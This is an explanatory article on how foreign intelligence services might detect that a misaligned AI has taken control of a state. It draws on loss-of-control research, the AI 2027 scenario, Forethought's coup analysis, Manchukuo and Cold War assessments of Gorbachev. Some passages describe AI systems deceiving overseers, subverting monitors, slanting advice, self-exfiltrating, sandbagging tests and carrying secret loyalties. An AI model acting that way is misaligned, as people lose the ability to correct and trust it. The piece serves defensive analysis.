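# How foreign governments could recognize that a rival state has fallen under AI control

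## What it would mean for an AI to control a state

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of their work, including some defence planning and sensitive administration. Mostly, officials delegate a task or a decision to an AI system and keep the power to overrule it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have described a different outcome, in which a system comes to direct a government towards ends that no human in it chose. Presidents, ministers and generals might stay in office, appear in public and sign orders, and some of them might believe that they were governing. Other states would have to work out, from a distance and with incomplete information, who or what was directing the government.

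No one has confirmed a case of an AI controlling a state. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control, and interviewed 14 practitioners from intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety. They wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their methods against real incidents because none had been confirmed. The existing evidence comes from the laboratory and falls far short of an AI running a country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists blackmail, attempted self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's computers) among the behaviours that researchers have observed in controlled experiments, and treats them as possible early warnings.

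### Capture and the reversal test

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Capture is the process by which a misaligned AI comes to control a state. In an AI-controlled state, a misaligned AI makes the important decisions and humans in the state can no longer reverse them. A state is not AI-controlled if a general seizes power with the help of obedient AI systems, because a human still rules. It is also not AI-controlled if a ministry lets software run its budget but could switch the software off.

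The practical test is therefore whether any person or group inside the state could still reverse its important decisions. A general staff, a party committee or a group of engineers with access to the data centres would count, even if the nominal leaders could not do so themselves.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it has four requirements. The controller must be able to set goals and later change them. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system that carry out the work must have goals close enough to the controller's.

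Suppose a cabinet votes to withdraw troops from a border. The vote only sets a goal. To achieve it, ministers also need reports from the border that the AI did not write, a way to get the order to the units, the means to overcome interference, and commanders who will work towards the withdrawal. If all of these run through a misaligned AI, the AI can prevent the withdrawal however the cabinet votes.

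Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels and is always relative to someone. An AI might run a tax office without anyone being able to correct it while the army still obeyed the president. That would be a serious failure, but the AI would not have captured the state. The decisions that matter for the test are those on war and peace, command of the armed forces, the largest items of spending and, above all, whether the AI keeps running, since people who can switch it off can probably recover control of the rest. Chin and colleagues also point out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. This would happen if a government collapsed after its AI systems failed.

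The test is hard for foreign observers to apply because it depends on what would happen if someone tried to overrule the AI. A president who has accepted every AI recommendation for a year may or may not have the power to refuse the next one. The two cases look alike from abroad until someone tries, and a well-run capture would give officials few reasons to do so.

### Where capture sits among kinds of loss of control

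Capture is one form of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus assessment by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition and builds its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

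By definition, people inside an AI-controlled state cannot regain control of it. Foreign governments might still be able to dislodge the AI through sanctions, sabotage or war, though with extreme losses. After the point of consolidation, outside resistance could no longer succeed, so recognizing AI control is most useful before then.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a finer scale with three grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They derived the grades by plotting those 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

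- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted version of a threshold that US agencies set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage which people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
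- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The other four scenarios fall here.

An AI capturing a single state is far more serious than deviation. It counts as a bounded loss of control as long as outsiders could undo it, and would become a strict one if the AI used that state to gain a permanent hold on the rest of the world. Stix and colleagues note that a strict loss of control could start in one or a few countries and would affect every country, so every government has an interest in what happens inside the others.

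The scale is an imperfect fit for an AI-controlled state. It uses economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, but such a state might grow richer for years and so register as harmless until very late. Stix and colleagues also exclude the general disempowerment of humans from their scope because it is so uncertain. They do note that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment when control was lost, and this describes capture better than the dollar thresholds do.

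### Advice, figureheads and open rule

An AI could control a state in three ways, which differ in how much an outsider could see.

The least visible form is rule by advice. Officials hold their offices and take formal decisions, but the AI supplies the facts and options and assesses those options, and nobody checks its work against other sources. Bollinger and colleagues describe a possible route to this, called "institutional compromise". An institution deploys an AI agent legitimately, the agent proves useful, and its operators review its work less and less critically until they have transferred authority they never meant to give. They think this requires no capabilities beyond those of today's AI systems. However, they are describing institutions in general, and it is a large step from one inattentive office to a whole government. Leaders who follow the AI's advice out of habit are also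 still delegating, provided that subordinates would obey a leader who stopped following it. The AI has control only if a leader's attempt to reject its advice would fail.

An AI could also rule through a figurehead, who holds office while the AI makes the decisions. The figurehead might be a willing partner, a frightened one, or a leader so isolated that orders go out in his or her name unseen. Under this arrangement, at least one human probably knows or suspects that something is wrong.

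Under open rule, the AI issues orders in its own name or no longer tries to hide its control. Foreign governments would face a grave problem at that stage, but they would have no difficulty recognising that the AI was in control.

Rule by advice and rule behind a figurehead are the hard cases to recognize because the state still produces speeches, decrees, budgets and troop movements as it did before. A misaligned AI also has good reason to keep up these appearances while people at home or abroad could still stop it. Rule by advice is even harder to detect because the president does make the decisions. A spy close to the president would truthfully report this, and the president would be honest in denying AI control. The spy would find no secret to steal unless someone in the government had noticed what the AI leaves out of its briefings. Innocent delegation to an AI can look much the same,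 as can a slow decline of human influence across a whole society with no single AI in charge.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how an AI might capture a state. Its events are hypothetical, so it is not evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI to arrive, though their median estimates were later. In one of the scenario's two endings, called "race", the captured state is the United States, so the foreign governments are those of every other country.

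In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain has a misaligned system, Agent-4, that is working against its developers. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo on the evidence of misalignment. Allies learn that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models. European leaders publicly accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

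In November Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it manages which evidence reaches the committee. The committee gives it more autonomy. China's leader, persuaded by his own experts that the misalignment is real, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the President declines.

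By December senior members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly everyone with access spends hours a day doing so. It slants its advice and trades favours, like a very good lobbyist. It does not attempt a coup, because the humans could probably still "pull the plug". The narrator still says this was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

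In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI system Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in 2028, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the system meant to monitor it. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. American commanders overcome their reluctance to take humans out of the loop. Both countries open special economic zones with AI as the central planner, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

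In 2029 the two powers agree to end the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. The United States swaps its chips under international monitoring. The agreement is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and the human leaders only pretend to lead. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The reversal test gives a slightly different chronology from the narrator's. In December 2027 the United States is not yet an AI-controlled state, since people could probably still switch Agent-5 off. By 2029 it clearly is. The change happens somewhere in between, but *AI 2027* gives no date for it and nobody in the story notes it. Human leaders gradually go from ruling on the AI's advice to being close to figureheads. About two and a half years pass between the last plausible chance to switch Agent-5 off and the open attack.

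Foreigners in the story get their best evidence early. The leaked memo of October 2027 is alarming and public, but it concerns a company's product at a time when humans still run the government. Afterwards they can see an economic boom, calmer politics, generous support for people who lose their jobs, a military build-up against a known rival, and finally a disarmament treaty, all of which have ordinary explanations. The Chinese AI is the only outside observer that understands the situation, as it recognises in Agent-5 the behaviour it would adopt itself. It makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone.

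The scenario assumes an AI that hides almost perfectly, so it cannot show how likely such concealment is. A less capable system might make mistakes that a foreign service could catch. By the scenario's own account, its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026, and the rise from research assistant to superhuman system could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than depicted. A slower rise would leave more time to notice. The scenario is more useful for showing that a capture could be coherent from the inside and look unremarkable from the outside.

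In a later story from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States threatens any host with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats, and offers computing power to states that let inspectors search their large data centres for traces of Agent-4. More than a dozen countries refuse and begin using it, at first for low-stakes tasks. In this version it is much easier to know that a government runs a suspect AI, but that does not settle how far the AI decides for that government. Again, another AI, this time the Americans' own, tells the White House how much control its counterparts have.

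### The kinds of intelligence

A human-run intelligence service trying to judge for itself whether an AI controls a rival state would draw on four kinds of intelligence. Human sources are people with access to a government who secretly report on it to a foreign one. Intercepted signals are communications and other electronic emissions that an agency collects without the sender's consent. Imagery is pictures of the ground, mostly from satellites and aircraft. Open sources are whatever the public can lawfully obtain, such as speeches, newspapers, procurement records and regulatory filings.

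Bollinger and colleagues conclude that no single discipline covers the detection of AI loss of control. Their interviewees had most confidence in watching network traffic to the small number of cloud providers that run the most capable models, a method close to signals intelligence. For an AI embedded in an institution, Bollinger and colleagues look instead to budgets, procurement records and filings. They also accept that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the companies and institutions that run the AI hold many of the most informative records, such as the model's internal logs. In a captured state, the AI might control those records.

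## Telling AI control apart from coups, puppet governments and policy change

Governments change their behaviour all the time, nearly always for human reasons. A foreign intelligence service that notices a sharp change in a rival state has at least six explanations to consider:

- The leader has changed course.
- A new human faction rules behind a figurehead.
- A small group has seized power using AI systems that are loyal to it.
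- Officials delegate heavily to AI but can still overrule it.
- A foreign power directs the government.
- A misaligned AI directs the government.

Only the last explanation makes the state AI-controlled. No two of the explanations can be true at the same time, but the correct one could change within months. Officials who delegate to an AI can lose the power to overrule it, as they do in *AI 2027*, and a usurper can lose control of the AI that brought him to power.

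### Ordinary politics and heavy delegation

If a leader has changed course, the new policy should trace back to a person. The leader argues for it, promotes people who agree, meets resistance from those who lose by it, and retreats on some points when it goes badly. Mikhail Gorbachev greatly changed Soviet policy in a few years, so a sudden change of direction is weak evidence of anything more than a change of policy. Foreign governments could distinguish this from AI control if the leader later dropped part of the policy against the advice of the government's AI systems and the ministries complied, because that would show a human was still deciding.

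When a faction rules behind a figurehead, what the state does differs from what the leader wants. AI control could have the same effect, but the two differ in who gains. A faction has to reward its supporters, and its members have relatives, businesses, home regions and enemies, so appointments, contracts and arrests should favour a network that outsiders can identify. Factions also quarrel, and the losers sometimes defect. If defectors from the army, the treasury and the leader's office all named the same few people as the source of orders, that would be strong evidence against AI control. Under an AI, each defector might name the office above his own and sincerely believe the orders came from there.

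Delegation is harder to tell apart from AI control, since it would also bring AI-drafted orders, quick decisions and few disagreements. The best evidence of mere delegation is that an official rejects an important recommendation and the state acts on the rejection. It would also be good evidence if a ministry switched its system off for a week and carried on governing. A rejection is stronger evidence when it concerns command of the armed forces or the AI's own shutdown than when it concerns road repairs, because an AI trying to hide its control could more easily give way on minor matters.

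### Coups by people whose AI obeys them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) describes the kind of human seizure of power that would look most like AI control to foreign governments. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. The systems available when it was published were far less capable.

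Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, strike or leak information. This spreads power through a society. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that check.

One scenario is a loyal AI workforce, in which a head of state or company chief replaces staff with AI systems that obey one person. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this stage. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots would carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

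AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to arrange this. A chief executive could tell an obedient AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into their successors, until a compromised model designed the army's drones. Testing the drones when the army buys them may be too late, because the compromised models could put great effort into passing the tests. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because the work was laborious and the deception that researchers had trained into models was easy to discover. It expected both obstacles to shrink once AI could do AI research.

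The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best AI systems. Rising costs or government centralisation could leave very few advanced AI projects, and a handful of executives or officials could then demand unrestricted use of these systems. They could use the systems to design weapons, find vulnerabilities in military networks or plan a political takeover. They could also hide the systems' capabilities by telling a secretly loyal model to perform badly in tests.

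These conditions reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce can insert secret loyalties, exclusive access can make those loyalties too hard for any outside auditor to detect, and an AI adviser secretly loyal to the plotters can mislead their opponents. To seize power, the plotters might give orders through a badly designed chain of command, activate a secret loyalty, hack the military's machines, or use a force they have built in secret. They would not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

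AI could also help with older methods of seizing power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. In another of its scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell all personnel at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

From abroad, the aftermath of a coup whose leader governed through AI systems would closely resemble AI control. AI systems would fill posts that people once held, ministers could not overrule them, and the army would carry out orders that nobody had publicly explained. The new ruler could even replace his closest allies with AI systems, which would leave foreign intelligence services with few people to recruit.

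If a human ruler is in control, that person can change what the AI is trying to do. The ruler is also likely to care about personal safety, money, family and old grudges. Foreign governments could therefore distinguish this case from AI control by checking whether state policy follows changes in the ruler's life or opinions. For example, if the ruler makes peace after a serious illness and the machines stop fighting, the ruler is in control. Seemingly pointless spending on the ruler's home village would be modest evidence of human control.

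Forethought also considers plotters who don't know that their AI is misaligned. A coup staged with systems that only pretend to be loyal could well succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. This is the worst case for an outside observer, because control of the state would pass from the usurper to the AI without a second coup that outsiders could notice. A foreign service that had correctly identified the usurper as the ruler would have to keep checking whether his systems still obeyed him, since its earlier evidence could be out of date.

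Forethought warns that coup leaders might use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. A borderline case would arise if the ruler died and the AI faithfully carried on. No human could then reverse the state's decisions, but the AI would still be doing what its user had intended. Because the AI would not be misaligned, the state would fall outside the definition of AI control, although other governments might find it just as dangerous.

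### Control and influence: the case of Manchukuo

Diplomats and lawyers have long dealt with states that secretly or half-secretly take orders from another state. The international lawyer James Crawford distinguished formal independence, where a state's own institutions have the legal authority to govern, from actual independence, where they have real power to do so. Under international law, a state can rely on an ally for its defence, or follow a neighbour's wishes for years, and remain independent in both senses. It loses actual independence when an outside power systematically and permanently overrides its decisions on a wide range of important matters.

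The best-documented attempt to apply this distinction concerned Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-eastern China in 1932. The case is only an analogy for AI control, because the hidden rulers were human.

On the night of 18 September 1931, fighting broke out near the city of Mukden, now Shenyang. China reported that Japanese troops had opened fire without provocation (League of Nations, 1933). The Japanese army claimed that one of its patrols had heard an explosion by the railway and come under Chinese fire. According to EBSCO's *Japan Withdraws from the League of Nations*, the Japanese military had staged the attack as a pretext for invasion. Japanese troops took the main towns of Manchuria over the following months. On 1 March 1932 a new state came into being there, with Puyi, China's last Qing emperor, as its powerless head. Japan described it as the product of a local independence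 movement.

The League sent a five-member commission from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, led by the Earl of Lytton. Its report, which the League distributed on 1 October 1932, used several kinds of evidence about who ruled.

The commission found that serving and retired Japanese officials had conceived and organised the movement that led to the state, using the names of certain Chinese individuals, with help and direction from Japan's General Staff. Time quoted the commission's conclusion that the regime did not come from "a genuine and spontaneous independence movement".

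The commissioners also compared officials' titles with their actual powers. The prime minister and the nominal heads of departments were Chinese, with Japanese officials and advisers beside them. The commission concluded that these advisers went beyond technical advice and controlled and directed the administration. One Japanese general ranked above them as special ambassador, commander of the occupying army and governor of Japan's leased territory nearby, and he also had control over the region's main railway company.

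Local opinion was harder to establish. *The Manchurian Incident, the League of Nations* describes how the commissioners met residents secretly and with great difficulty, and a banker named Gong Tianmin urged young Christians to write to them. Many of the letters the commission received came from students and young people who refused to recognise Manchukuo.

The commission accepted that the Japanese advisers were not under Tokyo's formal command and that their policy sometimes differed from that of the Japanese government and army. On important questions, however, Japanese authority increasingly prevailed. Japan's troops, railway company and consuls gave it "in every contingency the means of exercising an irresistible pressure". The commissioners only had to establish who would win if the Chinese ministers ever resisted, without tracing each decree to a Japanese author. The reversal test addresses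 the same question about an AI.

Japan had recognised Manchukuo in September 1932, before the League published the commission's report. In November it argued, in the League of Nations' *Observations of the Japanese Government* (1932), that the commission had visited too briefly and sifted the evidence badly. The League's Assembly adopted the commission's account of events on 24 February 1933 by 42 votes to 1, with Japan against and Siam abstaining. The United States, which was not a member, replied that its own representatives' reports substantially agreed with this account. Japan left the League a month later and kept Manchuria.

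On 28 September 1931 Japan's delegate told the League's Council that troops were withdrawing and that there would never be any question of a military occupation. Ten days later the army bombed the city of Chinchow. Lytton later counted six occasions on which the army's actions had contradicted the delegate's position. Foreigners could see the contradiction but could not tell from it whether the delegate was lying or the civilian government had lost control of its army. A state under AI control could show the same contradiction between its statements and its actions, and foreign governments could have the same difficulty interpreting it.

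### Which puppet-state criteria fit an AI

Crawford drew four criteria for a puppet state from Manchukuo and similar cases: an outside power created it illegally, by force or the threat of force; most of its population does not support it; it follows foreign direction on important matters; and nationals of the dominant state fill its more important posts.

The test of illegal origin does not work for AI control, because an AI could take over a lawful government without changing its constitution, borders or officials. Popular support is not a much better test. About 28 million of Manchuria's 30 million inhabitants were Chinese or had assimilated, and they had an obvious reason to reject Japanese rule, but people living under an AI might be getting richer and not know that anything had changed.

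An AI holds no post and has no nationality, so a list of officials would not reveal its control. The reasoning behind the criterion is still useful, because in Manchukuo the ministers' assistants held the power. Analysts could list the steps a decision must pass through, such as briefing, drafting, sending the order, checking that it is genuine and making the payment, and then identify those where officials depend on one AI system and have no human alternative.

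The test of who directs the government on important matters carries over best, provided the controller need not be foreign. Japan exerted pressure through soldiers, trains and consuls, whereas an AI would use communications, payments, electricity and autonomous weapons. The Lytton Commission already knew which outside power to investigate, and it could travel through the country and meet people. Investigators of an AI takeover might have neither advantage, because they might not know which AI system was in control or what its goals were, and a captured government could keep them out or choose whom they met.

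If a foreign power is directing a government, that government's decisions should serve the foreign power's interests and change when its policy changes, which distinguishes a puppet state from an AI-controlled one. AI could also blur this distinction. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, so a minister's AI adviser could secretly serve a neighbouring country. That state would still be a puppet, because a foreign human government would be giving the orders.

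### What would count against AI control

If a misaligned AI directs the government, probably nobody in the state will pass the reversal test, not even the apparent leader. The interests of a person, faction or foreign state probably won't explain what the government does. When aims conflict, the government will probably put the AI's own survival and resources first.

AI control is hard to rule out because it can be made to fit almost any evidence. Analysts can dismiss a quarrel between ministers as staged by the AI, or treat apparent normality as a sign that the AI is hiding. When no human seems to benefit, it may only mean that the foreign service has not found the beneficiary. Analysts can limit the problem by agreeing beforehand on what would lower their suspicion, such as a long shutdown during which the government goes on making policy, a successful human change to the AI's objectives,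 or an inspection by engineers who do not rely on the system they are inspecting. A sufficiently capable AI might fake one of these, but faking all of them in front of different witnesses would be harder.

### Ranking the explanations

Intelligence services have a standard technique for choosing between explanations, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst makes a table with all the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and records in each cell whether the two are consistent. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, since it cannot help to choose between them. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, even if another has more evidence in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on one doubtful item, and lists future events that would confirm or overturn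 it. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

Suppose that a foreign service has five pieces of evidence about an imaginary state. In the table, C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Leader's new course | New faction | Coup with loyal AI | Delegation | Foreign power | Misaligned AI |
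|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state drops long-held aims within a year | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| AI systems draft most government orders | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| No person or group at home seems to have gained | C | I | I | C | C | C |
| No foreign state seems to have gained | C | C | C | C | I | C |
| The leader cancels a large project, but work continues | I | C | C | I | C | C |
| Items against | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

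The top two rows are the most striking, but they fit every column, so only the other three help tell the columns apart. The last row assumes that any faction or coup group works from behind the named leader and can ignore that leader's orders.

AI control ranks first because no evidence contradicts it. That should worry the analyst more than it persuades her, because an explanation that fits almost any evidence will tend to rank first when explanations are ranked by counting contradictions. The ranking could also change easily. Leaders of ordinary governments sometimes cancel projects that contractors and local officials keep going. If that happened here, or if the source was wrong, no evidence would contradict a leader's change of course or heavy delegation either, and both would tie with AI control.

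When explanations tie, ACH has no step for taking into account how common each one is to begin with, which would require a probability calculation. Leaders change policy every year, but nobody has confirmed an AI-controlled state.

Critics have also pointed out that working row by row makes analysts less likely to notice when pieces of evidence depend on one another. This matters in a state where one AI system may produce the trade figures, company registers and project reports, because the last three rows of the table could then all come from the same source.

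### Whether the technique improves judgement

The American government recommended ACH in a 2009 manual, and the British Ministry of Defence recommended it in 2013, although there was little evidence that it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in ACH and told them to use it. The other half had no ACH training and could work as they liked.

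The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe. The right answer was the tribe with 30% of the population. Combining the facts with the population shares, and treating the facts as independent, gave it a 46% chance, against 31% for the largest tribe.

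Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose correctly (36%), compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Only three analysts in the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 in the untrained group. The table above also leaves out how rare each explanation is.

The training did change some habits. Twenty of the ACH analysts considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained analysts, and 15 checked whether their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one. But just five followed the central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each tribe. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could check for consistency were consistent.

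*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts in the same experiment gave to each tribe. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Because this study measured the same people again, it adds less than a new experiment would. Earlier studies were even smaller. In one with 24 participants, which Dhami and colleagues review, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without analysis experience but not in those with it. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario.

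The British experiment had only 50 participants, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The task was also far tidier than real intelligence work, since every fact was accurate and came with a number. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to do better on a hard one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, which they tested, but less convincing for coming up with explanations. The instructions named all four tribes, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. An intelligence service that has never seen an AI-controlled state may need that help more than it needs a way to score the explanations it already has.

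## How Western intelligence read the Soviet Union under Gorbachev

Between 1985 and 1991, American intelligence agencies had to judge whether the closed Soviet state had changed its aims while its institutions looked much the same. Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985 and at first governed through the same Communist Party, ministries and secret police as his predecessors. The United States has since declassified many of the agencies' papers, so outsiders can compare what analysts wrote with what happened. The case is only an analogy for AI control, because the agencies never had to ask whether humans were in charge.

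National Intelligence Estimates gave the president and senior officials the intelligence agencies' joint view, and an agency that disagreed could print a dissent. The Office of Soviet Analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also wrote its own papers. Analysts for both had few secrets to draw on and relied heavily on speeches, party meetings, laws, the Soviet press and personnel changes. Garthoff, in *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*, writes that the CIA seldom had inside information on Soviet politics, and that outside academics could compete with its work.

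### The first two years

CIA analysts soon saw that Gorbachev was serious about the economy. In the summer of 1985 they described a campaign for discipline and higher productivity, with no comprehensive programme behind it yet. In September they judged that his economic measures fit a leader who wanted serious change eventually but was aiming for modest gains first. MacEachin writes in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that analysts called Gorbachev a new kind of leader in their early papers, but gave him poor odds if he only meant to repair the existing system. MacEachin ran the Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to March 1989, so he is defending his own record.

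The agencies did much worse on foreign policy. In September 1986 they concluded in a special estimate that Gorbachev wanted to revive the détente of the 1970s, when tension with the West was lower, to reduce what his economy spent on arms. The analysts had noticed that Soviet statements contained less ideology and more talk of interdependence between nations. They thought he might make modest cuts in military manpower, but they did not expect major concessions on security. They wrote that nothing would force him to compromise substantially on arms control for the next two years or so, and that he would become more stubborn if the United States kept its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. They also expected Soviet troops to stay in Afghanistan unless Moscow could preserve the regime there.

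In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, even though the United States had not given up its missile shield. He accepted unequal cuts and intrusive inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. In 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the last left in February 1989. Garthoff writes that the judgements of 1986 "could not have been more wrong", although he accepts that the clearest evidence of Gorbachev's radicalism came later.

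One reason for the mistake was an old habit of explaining Soviet concessions as new tactics in pursuit of unchanged aims. American analysts had used this explanation in January 1947, when Moscow made concessions over Trieste. CIA analysts used it again in August 1987, in a paper on Gorbachev's foreign policy advisers. The analysts also warned in that paper that many past assumptions about the Soviet Union no longer held, but they did not explore the implications.

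The explanation is hard to disprove, since a sceptic can call any concession a tactic. It had also served the agencies well. Nikita Khrushchev loosened Stalin's system in the 1950s, and Leonid Brezhnev's government considered market reforms in 1965. Both times, American analysts saw pressure for deeper change, but the system's main institutions survived. An analyst in 1986 therefore had reason to expect the same outcome again.

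The economy offered a better clue. According to MacEachin, his office argued within Gorbachev's first year that Gorbachev would eventually have to confront the cost of defence if he was serious about growth. The office tried to record a dissent from a 1986 estimate of future Soviet nuclear forces, arguing that buying those forces would defeat his economic plans. The analysts saw that the state could not pursue both growth and a military buildup for long, and they inferred that the buildup would give way.

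### "Whither Gorbachev"

The CIA's *Whither Gorbachev* (November 1987) was the agencies' first overall assessment of Gorbachev's reforms. They now believed he was convinced the system needed significant changes. They thought he wanted a "halfway house", in which the Communist Party kept its primacy but allowed more debate, less repression and a larger role for markets. Abroad, they believed he still had the traditional objectives of security, influence and the advance of communism, but would pursue them with more flexible diplomacy and less military intimidation.

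The analysts compared Gorbachev's radical rhetoric with his actions and found that the two matched only on glasnost, his policy of greater openness in public debate. Elections with several candidates were still an experiment, and the laws used to imprison dissidents remained largely intact. He had few tangible accomplishments in foreign policy.

They considered four futures for the 1990s:

- Rejuvenation of the existing system, with better managers and limited reforms, was the most likely.
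- Systemic reform, with lasting openness and a much larger role for markets, had a small chance, "perhaps less than one in three".
- A return to a harsher, more centralised rule was less likely still.
- Democratic socialism, with a pluralistic society and a more radical push for a market economy, had virtually no chance under any circumstances.

These odds were soon out of date. In March 1989 Soviet voters defeated many Communist candidates in national elections, and a year later the party formally lost its monopoly of power. The agencies had assumed that the party's controlling role would go unquestioned even under systemic reform, and they had seen little chance that unrest among national minorities would threaten the regime. They had understood Gorbachev's aims much better than the consequences of pursuing them.

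In the most useful section of the estimate, "How Will We Know?", the agencies listed in advance the signs of progress towards systemic reform. If reform was advancing, central ministries would dictate a smaller share of factories' output, and factories would negotiate more of their own prices. The press would discuss Stalin, foreign policy and defence more freely. Courts would sometimes rule against the government, and the government would obey. At a party conference the following June, Gorbachev would replace another 20% or so of the Central Committee, where resistance to him was strongest. If analysts saw no continuing movement of this kind, they should conclude that reform was in trouble.

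Outsiders could check many of these signs without a spy in the Kremlin, and a government only pretending to reform would have had to make real sacrifices to produce some of them. But the list mostly measured a known programme's progress at home, and was less help in deciding whether Soviet aims abroad had changed.

### Reform or purge

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Lieutenant General William Odom, disagreed so strongly that the agencies printed his view among the estimate's main findings. He thought Gorbachev's real purpose was to revive the party and restore its central control, and that glasnost and economic reform were ways to recruit intellectuals as allies against officials who resisted a purge. Odom pointed out that economic reforms in the Soviet bloc had always accompanied leadership struggles and purges, and had often failed to improve the economy. He also considered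 the measures so far rather modest compared with Khrushchev's. He thought the most likely outcome was stagnation at home and an active foreign policy that would challenge the United States even more.

Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, took a similar position in a memorandum that same month. He listed continuities such as military modernisation, support for client states and efforts to weaken American alliances. He found it hard to detect fundamental changes, under way or in prospect, in how the Soviets governed or in their main aims abroad. Two months later he said publicly that Gorbachev did not intend a fundamental transformation.

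Both sides had largely the same evidence. A reformer and a purger would each dismiss obstructive officials, encourage the press to expose them and promise a better economy. To tell the two apart, analysts needed an action that one of them would avoid. Odom identified one himself when he argued that moving political power by law or through elections was very unlikely, because it would destroy the central authority that Gorbachev needed. In 1989 Gorbachev let voters reject party officials, which he had strong reason not to do if Odom's theory was right.

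Odom misread Gorbachev's purpose but understood the weakness of the Soviet state. He warned that the campaign could release social forces that Gorbachev would later have to control, and could cause major disorder in Eastern Europe. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, recalled in 2001 that Odom had foreseen in the late 1970s that internal problems could bring down the Soviet Union by the end of the century.

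### The troop cuts of December 1988

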